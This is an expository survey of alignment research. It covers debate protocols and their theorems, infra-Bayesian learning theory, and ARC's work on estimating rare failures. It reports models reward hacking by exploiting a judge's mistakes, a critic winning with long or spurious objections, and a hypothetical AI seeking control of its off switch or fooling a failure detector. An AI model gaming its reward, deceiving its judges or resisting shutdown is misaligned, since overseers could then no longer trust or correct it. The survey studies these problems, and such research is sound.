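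In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out an argument of $T$ steps, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters need about $T\log T$ time, and people answer a constant number of questions however long the argument is. Alice can't obfuscate, because Bob can check each step separately. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which here means the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of either debater that can't coordinate their answers.

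A second theorem allows for people who give different answers to the same question. Small errors in the probabilities of these answers could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$, not with the length of the argument. The constant is very loose. Even for $K=1$, the protocol as printed takes $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$ samples, about 20 million human judgements, to settle one disputed step. The authors also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

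This result requires Alice to spell out the full argument in steps that people could check. A model that writes software would have to explain every piece of its code before Bob raised any objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The theorem therefore loses much of the appeal of the 2018 game, in which a debate follows one short path through an enormous argument.

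### Estimating where the errors are

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, brought back the short path. In the corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find Alice's mistake. Alice then chooses one of Bob's estimates to dispute and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Alice gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the closer Bob's estimate for the original question is to her answer. After that, she gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

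This removes the advantage of obfuscation. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

The protocol needs the argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. Without this condition, Bob could defeat a true claim by casting slight doubt on many subclaims. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice who knows only an unstable argument will lose, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to avoid accepting false ones.

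The guarantee is also weaker than the one from 2023 in three respects:

- It is average-case. Over a distribution of questions, training rewards Alice for answering correctly, but the judge may be wrong about a particular question.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates for Bob for each one for Alice.
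- The bound on Bob's computing cost contains the factor $2^{3q}$. This is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and more than $10^{89}$ for 99.

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and joined the paper as authors. The corrected condition is equivalent to one that complexity theorists already used for a different purpose. Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol based on that condition.

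### A limit on how fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented that protocol in October. It illustrates the protocol with a conclusion that people would accept if most papers in a field were sound and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are sound and support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of picking one she is wrong about.

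If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single false claim makes the conclusion wrong, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as one in 50. The new protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Bob is right, Alice loses, even if the conclusion is true.

The measure of sensitivity works for any rule $f$ that combines the answers $z_1,\dots,z_q$ to the subclaims. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them changes the verdict. Now give each answer a non-negative weight $t_i$, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight for which this is possible:

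$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min\Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Bigr\}.$$

If 66 of 99 papers give positive answers, reversing any 17 of those answers changes the majority. A weight of 1/17 on each positive answer gives a sensitivity of 66/17, just under the 4 that Li and colleagues give for two thirds of a large number of papers. If only 50 of the 99 are positive, each positive answer is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is 50. A conclusion that needs all 99 subclaims to be true has a sensitivity of 99. Rejecting that conclusion because of one specific false subclaim has a sensitivity of only 1, since Bob knows which subclaim to check.

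Before the debate, the parties agree on the combining rule, a depth $d$ and a sensitivity limit $\rho$. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If these answers don't yield the current claim under the agreed rule, Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is greater than $\rho$, Alice loses.
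4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight $t_i$. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After $d$ levels, a person answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if that answer matches Alice's.

Suppose Alice's current claim is false, and let $B$ be the set of subclaims that Alice answers wrongly. Reversing these answers makes every answer correct, which reverses the verdict. So $B$ is a sensitive block and has weight at least 1. The total weight is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a subclaim in $B$ with probability at least $1/\rho$, and Alice then has to defend another false claim. After $d$ levels, Alice loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

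With three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, the full argument ends in $99^3 = 970{,}299$ questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at most 4, a single debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least one in $4^3 = 64$. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss exposes a lie. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of exposing a lie to at least 95%, the same kind of amplification as in the Miller–Rabin test. The next table shows how quickly the number of debates needed rises as the majority gets smaller, assuming that the argument has the same form at all three levels.

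| Subclaims Alice says are true | Sensitivity | Chance of exposing a lie in one debate | Debates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 4 (rounded up) | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 60 of 99 | 5.5 | 1 in 162 | 485 |
| 55 of 99 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 | 2,306 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99 of 99, all needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last case it would be cheaper to check every question.

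The protocol covers exactly the same problems as prover-estimator debate, so this time strengthening the guarantee did not narrow its scope. The guarantee is worst-case, meaning that it holds for every individual question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't have to know which are false or estimate their probabilities, but Alice still has to know the correct answer to every subclaim.

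### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these arguments, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, and both can see Alice's whole argument. Suppose the final questions are all different and every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. If Bob and the judge can consult human judgement $m$ times in total, then some other set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes their chance of accepting it by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. This is because they can't check every answer, so there is always some set of answers that matters to the conclusion but that they rarely check.

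In the three-level example, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 answers ($0.9 \times 64$, rounded up) to be right 95% of the time. The protocol's 191 debates use one answer each, so the protocol is within a factor of about three of the best possible. The bound applies to each argument separately, not just to the hardest ones.

The count includes the answers that Bob predicts without asking anyone, so the limit applies to the debaters' work, not to people's time. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, which can be learned about only by asking questions. Classical interactive proofs are more powerful because they use the internal structure of the computation they check, as a circuit lower bound can. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because someone would have to "read the code" of a person's mind. They suggest that some milder departure from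 the black box may be possible, or that Bob might exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

### Less human time, or a single AI

The human time a debate needs is a separate quantity, and it can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures it as the number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to read. Suppose a circuit with $s$ gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's index, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

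The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. For a million-bit question, this is around 20 bits. That is the minimum for any problem in which every bit matters, and a problem that takes a trillion gates may need only 43. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Proving a slightly higher lower bound on the judge's reading, $\log_2 n + 6$ bits for some problem in NP, would have set a new record for circuit lower bounds at the time.

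In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi drop the second debater. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown in 2025 that a single untrusted AI can't prove the result of every computation that consults a black box. But it can if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

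The AI commits to a full list of human answers and proves that they lead to its conclusion, and the verifier then checks a few of the answers at random. If the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in one sixth of the answers, a false conclusion requires more errors than that, so 17 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. The difficult part is stopping the AI from changing its list when later questions depend on earlier answers, so the AI sends short checksums of its answers at the start.

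The drawback is that someone has to write the whole computation down as a circuit in advance, whereas Alice can invent an argument during a debate. According to Li and colleagues, this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity for a single step, but neither framework as a whole includes the other. Two groups working on different protocols arrived at nearly the same condition, which is encouraging because it makes the condition look less like a quirk of one proof.

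### Experiments with models and people

The 2018 paper included a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. When two agents competed to convince it by revealing six pixels in total, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. In experiments with language, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

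The most relevant recent experiment is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training, and its opinion of each solution set the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

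| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of two percentage points closes 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, the critic kept accuracy close to its peak for many more training steps. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. This stability is valuable on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

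The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. In a similar experiment with a different model, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

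The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across its experiments, 507 people judged arguments about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

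Even after a debate, the judges did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges gave mixed results. With no instruction to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Neither experiment tests the recent theorems directly. The debaters did not split claims into subclaims over several levels, and nobody measured how sensitive their arguments were. The results are still relevant to the theorems' assumptions, especially those about the judge.

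### Assumptions about people, arguments and training

Most of the assumptions that researchers have dropped since 2018 were about the debaters, while those about human judgement have changed much less. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a fixed function that gives every final question one answer, and their theorem defines the correct conclusion as the one those answers support. If people are wrong about the final questions, the protocol can reliably reach a false conclusion.

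Even random mistakes make dishonesty harder to detect. Suppose people get 5% of the final questions wrong, independently and at random. In the three-level example, an honest Alice then loses 5% of debates and a dishonest Alice may lose only 6.4%, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability takes about 2,900 debates instead of 191, and is possible only if the error rate is known.

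Repetition does not correct systematic errors, just as a majority vote could not help Kearns's weak learner when it made the same mistake in every run. A dishonest debater could look for false claims that people reliably believe. AI judges, which developers would need because human time is expensive, have systematic biases too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists three from earlier research: a preference for answers in certain positions, for longer answers and for the judge's own output. Kenton and colleagues set word limits in their experiment in response to the preference for longer answers.

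Panels of judges may help if their members make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges gave a significant gain. When a panel of similar AI judges discussed a debate, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority corrected its answer.

The theorems also need arguments with low sensitivity at every step. Evidence from many studies can have this form, but a mathematical proof usually doesn't, because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. That seems sensible, especially now that AI systems can write such proofs, but many practical arguments also fail if any step is false. Depth is also a problem,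 because with a sensitivity of 4, ten levels reduce the chance of exposing a lie in one debate to about one in a million. It is still unknown how many important questions have arguments with both low sensitivity and few levels.

Finally, a theorem about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Irving and colleagues listed that as a separate hope in 2018. Li and colleagues argue that a dominant strategy should be easier to learn than one that depends on the opponent, but they report no training experiment. The incentive to be honest may also be weak, since a dishonest Alice in the three-level example can still win 63 debates out of 64. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and their debates consisted of only a critique, or a critique and a reply.

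## The learning-theoretic agenda and learning with incomplete models

The debate theorems don't cover how the debaters learn. The learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy first described in 2018, makes learning the subject of its theorems. Most theorems about learning assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses fully describes the world. We can't expect this to hold for an AI system in the real world, so Kosoy lets hypotheses describe the world only in part. In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak found an efficient algorithm that learns with such hypotheses in one simple class of problems.

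### Stating the goal before looking for an algorithm

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan. The method is to state precisely what a safe learner must achieve, then look for an algorithm that provably achieves it. The guarantee is usually a regret bound. If developers can define reward so that any serious harm sharply lowers it, a small enough bound on regret also limits the harm.

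A 2021 proposal by Kosoy requires that an AI assistant never make a person more likely to fail at a task than if the person worked alone. The two share a keyboard, and the person keeps reporting how likely success and failure seem. The assistant learns to imitate the person, samples several plans from its imitation, and picks the one it expects the person to be happiest with later. If the person alone has at most a 0.5% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the next hour, a plan picked from ten samples has at most a 5% chance of including one, however badly the assistant chooses. The assistant takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs that extra risk. The argument requires the person to judge the risk of irreversible mistakes accurately.

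Kosoy compares such proofs to those in cryptography, where a protocol proven secure can still fail to protect a user whose password is easy to guess. The proofs reduce the question of whether a system is safe to whether their assumptions hold, and people still have to check those assumptions.

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor with a rule for maximising expected reward. Even if someone could run AIXI, it would have no regret bound. One reason is traps, or irreversible mistakes. If one of two buttons permanently ends all reward and the learner can't tell which, no learner can guarantee low regret. Another reason is that a fact can be short but hard to find. If reward comes only after the learner enters a 40-bit password, the learner needs only 40 bits of information but has over a trillion passwords to try.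 Kosoy's recent theorems mostly set both difficulties aside and deal with the failure of realizability.

### Why no hypothesis is exactly right

A learner can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute with, and a complete description of the real world is far too large. The world also contains other agents, some as complex as the learner. If Alice's model of the world includes a full simulation of Bob, and Bob's includes a full simulation of Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. This circularity also causes the grain of truth problem in game theory.

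Kosoy sees Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, as another example. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only the closed box. Since the predictor can simulate the agent, the agent can't also simulate the predictor.

Agnostic learning doesn't assume realizability, but Kosoy and Pathak note that it usually needs an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect what happens next. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, instead allows a true hypothesis to be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe quite well how objects move when the robot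 pushes them, but not how people behave, especially if they react to the robot's earlier actions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the objects without specifying how the people behave.

Such a hypothesis consists of credal sets. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and the agent treats every distribution in it as possible without saying how likely each one is. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the best worst case over the set $K$:

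$$\max_a \min_{P \in K} E_P[r(a, y)]$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $r$ is the reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, illustrates the rule with a puzzle about urns. A bet pays \$100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If half the balls are red, this bet and the corresponding bet on black are each worth \$50. If the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet is worth \$40. People tend to prefer the urn with the known mixture for both bets. No single probability of red can explain this preference, because any such probability would make the two bets on the unknown urn worth \$100 in total.

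### Robust bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Robust bandits, which Kosoy's thesis calls imprecise bandits, are the simplest version with incomplete hypotheses. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary secretly picks one of them, $h^*$, as the truth. In each of $T$ rounds:

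1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees a random outcome $y_t$ from that distribution and gets the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The standard of comparison is the reward that someone who knew $h^*$ could guarantee against the worst adversary:

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T V^* - E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr]$$

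In one of the thesis's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is stable, so the city can learn it. But the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. No fixed distribution describes the split, and a small change in the lights' timing might shift it abruptly, so the standard bandit methods don't apply. A robust learner can estimate the total and prepare for the worst split.

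Low regret by this definition can be a modest achievement. Suppose the only hypothesis is that arm 1 pays \$1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Then $V^*$ is 0.4, and a learner that always plays arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have paid 70% of the time. If the hypothesis allows every possible outcome, $V^*$ is the lowest possible reward, so every learner meets the guarantee.

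However, Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, and the learner has to do well by the standard of each. If the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least 60% of the time, and this is true, the learner must average about 0.6. A regret bound's value therefore depends on whether the class contains hypotheses that are both true and informative. Comparing the learner with the best choice in hindsight would be more demanding, but when the environment has states, regret by that standard can grow exponentially with episode length.

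### From a regret bound to an efficient learner

The thesis studies a class of robust bandits in which each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the average outcome. Its algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the outcomes rule out a substantial part of the set. The learner therefore either gets a good reward or discovers that the hypothesis was wrong. Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, multiplied by a factor that includes the square of the hypothesis space's dimension.

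The factor also grows as the equations come closer to touching only the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In the extreme case, the equations become inequalities, and for one example with 21-dimensional arms the regret is at least about $T^{0.9}$. Over a million rounds, that is about 250,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Hypotheses of the form "on average, at most this much" can therefore be far harder to learn from than exact averages.

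The thesis ignored computing time. Kosoy thought the thesis mattered mainly for "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach". Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to reinforcement learning and replaced the square of the dimension with the dimension itself, but they had no efficient algorithm either.

Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear. If the learner plays arm $x$, the average outcome $y$ must satisfy

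$$Cy + Bx + d = 0,$$

where the learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. Their paper begins with a simpler, weaker algorithm, which plays in blocks of $n$ rounds and keeps to one arm throughout each block. It maintains an ellipsoid of arm–outcome combinations that it considers possible, and normally plays the arm with the best worst case inside it. At the end of a block, if the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret adds up as follows:

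- If the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner's estimate of the arm was right to within the noise, which is about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. The block costs about $\sqrt n$. There are at most about $T/n$ such blocks, so together they cost $T/\sqrt n$.
- If it lies outside, the block can cost as much as $n$. But every enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this happens only about $\log n$ times.

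The total $n + T/\sqrt n$ is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is about 10,000.

This algorithm wastes time by finishing blocks that have clearly gone wrong. The better one recomputes the average after every round. It allows outcomes outside the ellipsoid but penalizes them with weight $\lambda$, and ends the block once the accumulated penalty reaches $\lambda$. Each block then adds about $\lambda$ to the regret, plus $1/\lambda$ for every round in it. With about $\log T$ blocks, the total is roughly $\lambda + T/\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = \sqrt T$ gives regret of about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 over a million rounds. To reduce the average loss per round to 0.001, the first algorithm needs about a billion rounds and the second about a million.

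Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ regret bound mostly by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, working from their accumulated notes, improved it to $\sqrt T$. The exponent can't fall any further, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require regret of order $\sqrt T$. So the first bound was weak because of the algorithm, and the problem is no harder than ordinary linear bandits, at least in its dependence on $T$.

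Both algorithms run in polynomial time. The difficult step is choosing an arm, which means maximising a worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, so a known algorithm can solve the step as a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints. Both regret bounds also grow slowly enough to exclude Pitt's delaying trick.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show how little room there is around this result. The problem becomes NP-hard with any one of these changes:

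- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as they do when each outcome is one item from a finite list.
- The arms form a general polytope instead of a ball.
- The equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

Planning is hard in all three cases, so even someone who knew the true hypothesis couldn't find the best arm efficiently unless P equals NP. Kosoy and Pathak construct another example in which learning is hard even though planning is easy.

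The simplex is the most troubling of these cases because finite lists of outcomes are common. In one of the thesis's examples, a doctor observes each month which of three symptoms a patient has. The hardness results concern the worst case as problems grow, so they don't rule out an efficient method for small lists or for hypotheses with more structure. But they mean progress will probably come from finding the right structure rather than from extending the linear result a little at a time.

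### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) reports what it describes as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It doesn't test the algorithms from the regret theorems. The agent stores a finite set of evaluators, each combining a probability distribution with a record of value from possibilities that the data have ruled out, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. With a single evaluator, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

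One test used the two arms with payout probabilities in the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, so it could lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that was certain of the wrong probabilities chose the first and could lose up to 0.5. This comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

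They also tried Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the open box and either \$10 or nothing in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

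The most informative experiment had two arms that paid \$1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing \$1,000. The reported regrets imply 100 rounds per run and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either accurate or badly wrong. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

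| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Its initial probability of risk | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These regrets compare each agent with one that knew the true world, which is a stricter standard than $V^*$. The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The maximum regret there was 40, so an agent with a regret of 39.6 played the worse arm in almost every round.

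A Bayesian with a roughly accurate prior would also avoid disaster here. The better arm gains an extra 0.4 per pull but loses an average of 10 in a risky world, so a Bayesian who put the chance of risk above 4% would avoid it too. The experiment shows the value of caution when a prior could be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that caution requires infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues add that their implementation handles only small problems without states, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

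### Starting with easy cases

Kosoy makes as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once a solution exists. For example, an early version of her work on AI systems that hand decisions back to a person assumed that the person's most likely action was always the best one. A later version assumed only that the person avoided traps and sometimes took the best action, and the shared-keyboard proposal assumes even less.

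Individual papers in the learning-theoretic agenda can look remote from alignment. Kosoy's 2025 paper on ambiguous online learning studies a learner that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if one of its labels is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in $N$ rounds is either constant, about $\sqrt N$ or about $N$, depending on the class of hypotheses. In a comment on the announcement, a reader asked why anyone trying to solve alignment would need this paper, and suggested that few people do similar work partly because Kosoy rarely explains why it is necessary.

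Kosoy replied that a safety guarantee for a powerful learner first requires a precise guarantee about how it generalises from its training data, since otherwise nobody can know whether it has inferred the intended goal. A definition of human values would probably need similar guarantees, because it has to specify what people are good at achieving. Kosoy conjectures that what is missing is compositionality, people's understanding of the world as made of parts. To begin studying it, Kosoy chose a relatively easy case, prediction when the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis.

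That is a coherent reason to pursue the work, but the results so far are thin. In the announcement, Kosoy wrote that attempts to derive efficient compositional algorithms from the framework "haven't produced much so far", and that other approaches now looked more promising. The robust bandit results had also suggested that an easier version, with only one predicted label, was more natural to study.

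### Distance from real AI systems

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in 2021, though he praised Kosoy's work and hoped it would continue. Byrnes doubts that a system that only updates probabilities over a list of hypotheses can invent new concepts as well as people do. The human brain seems to invent them by trying out thoughts and finding some rewarding, and large neural networks may come to do something similar. A system that searches for useful thoughts this way could develop aims of its own, such as keeping control of its off switch. On Kosoy's approach, a regret bound would rule this out indirectly, because seizing the switch would score badly. Byrnes finds this too easy, and expects that any proof of such a bound for a capable system would have to address those dangers explicitly.

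Kosoy answers that regret bounds also apply to algorithms that don't look Bayesian. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior, and that deep learning systems already do, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior. If so, the theory covers the systems Byrnes has in mind. But the claim is hard to assess without a description of the prior, and it doesn't show how to prove the bound for a particular network, which was Byrnes's main point.

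Byrnes also suspected that infra-Bayesianism might be computationally intractable in practice. Kosoy and Pathak's paper gives evidence for and against this, since it presents an efficient learner for one class of problems but shows that closely related classes are computationally hard.

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described three ways the theory could become useful. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning that connects to it, or build new kinds of AI from algorithms they understand. Failing that, they could design practical systems by analogy with provably safe ones, much as deep Q-learning, a method that uses neural networks, imitates a simpler algorithm with known guarantees. The third seems the most attainable, but the safety guarantees would not carry over to the practical systems.

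Petillo also asked why researchers shouldn't collect data on existing systems and build theories from the patterns. Kosoy answered that a trend can break without warning when systems become more capable or developers switch to new algorithms, and that without a theory nobody knows where it will break. Climate scientists can predict warming that nobody has yet observed because they understand the physics. Kosoy agreed that theory and experiment should inform each other, but said her own research had little contact with experiments at the time and the field's main shortage was of theorists.

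The agenda may also run out of time. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so soon enough, and wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. In the interview she expected "multiple decades" before AI posed an existential risk, and gave this as a reason for continuing her research when MIRI, which had supported it, turned to policy. That estimate is harder to defend now that a model has improved one of the agenda's theorems. For the same reason, the remaining mathematics may take less time than Kosoy expected, at least for problems that researchers have already stated precisely.

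## Estimating a neural network's behaviour without sampling

A regret bound covers a whole class of learning problems but, as Byrnes objected, it is hard to prove one for a particular neural network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, starts from the particular network and aims to work out from its weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to happen. In May 2026 ARC researchers proved that, for wide networks with random weights, they can calculate the average output with less computation than they would need to estimate it by running the network. Nobody deploys random networks, so the theorem's value for alignment depends on whether the method extends to trained ones.

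### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple plan for making a model safer. A detector $C$ returns 1 if an output of the model $M$ is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for inputs that often cause failures and train the model to fail less often on them. This requires them to estimate the failure rate, which is the average of $C(M(x))$ over some distribution of inputs. A failure with a probability of one in a billion has about a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred million random samples, so sampling would provide few, if any, failures to train on.

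Knowing how the failure happens can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The failure rate is then $10^{-18}$. Finding a single failure by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but roughly three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

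Real networks have far more complicated structure, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. An explanation would be a formal object, perhaps as long as the network itself, that an algorithm would use to estimate the network's behaviour. The plan also needs a detector that a clever model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

### From heuristic arguments to a measurable target

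The agenda grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection.

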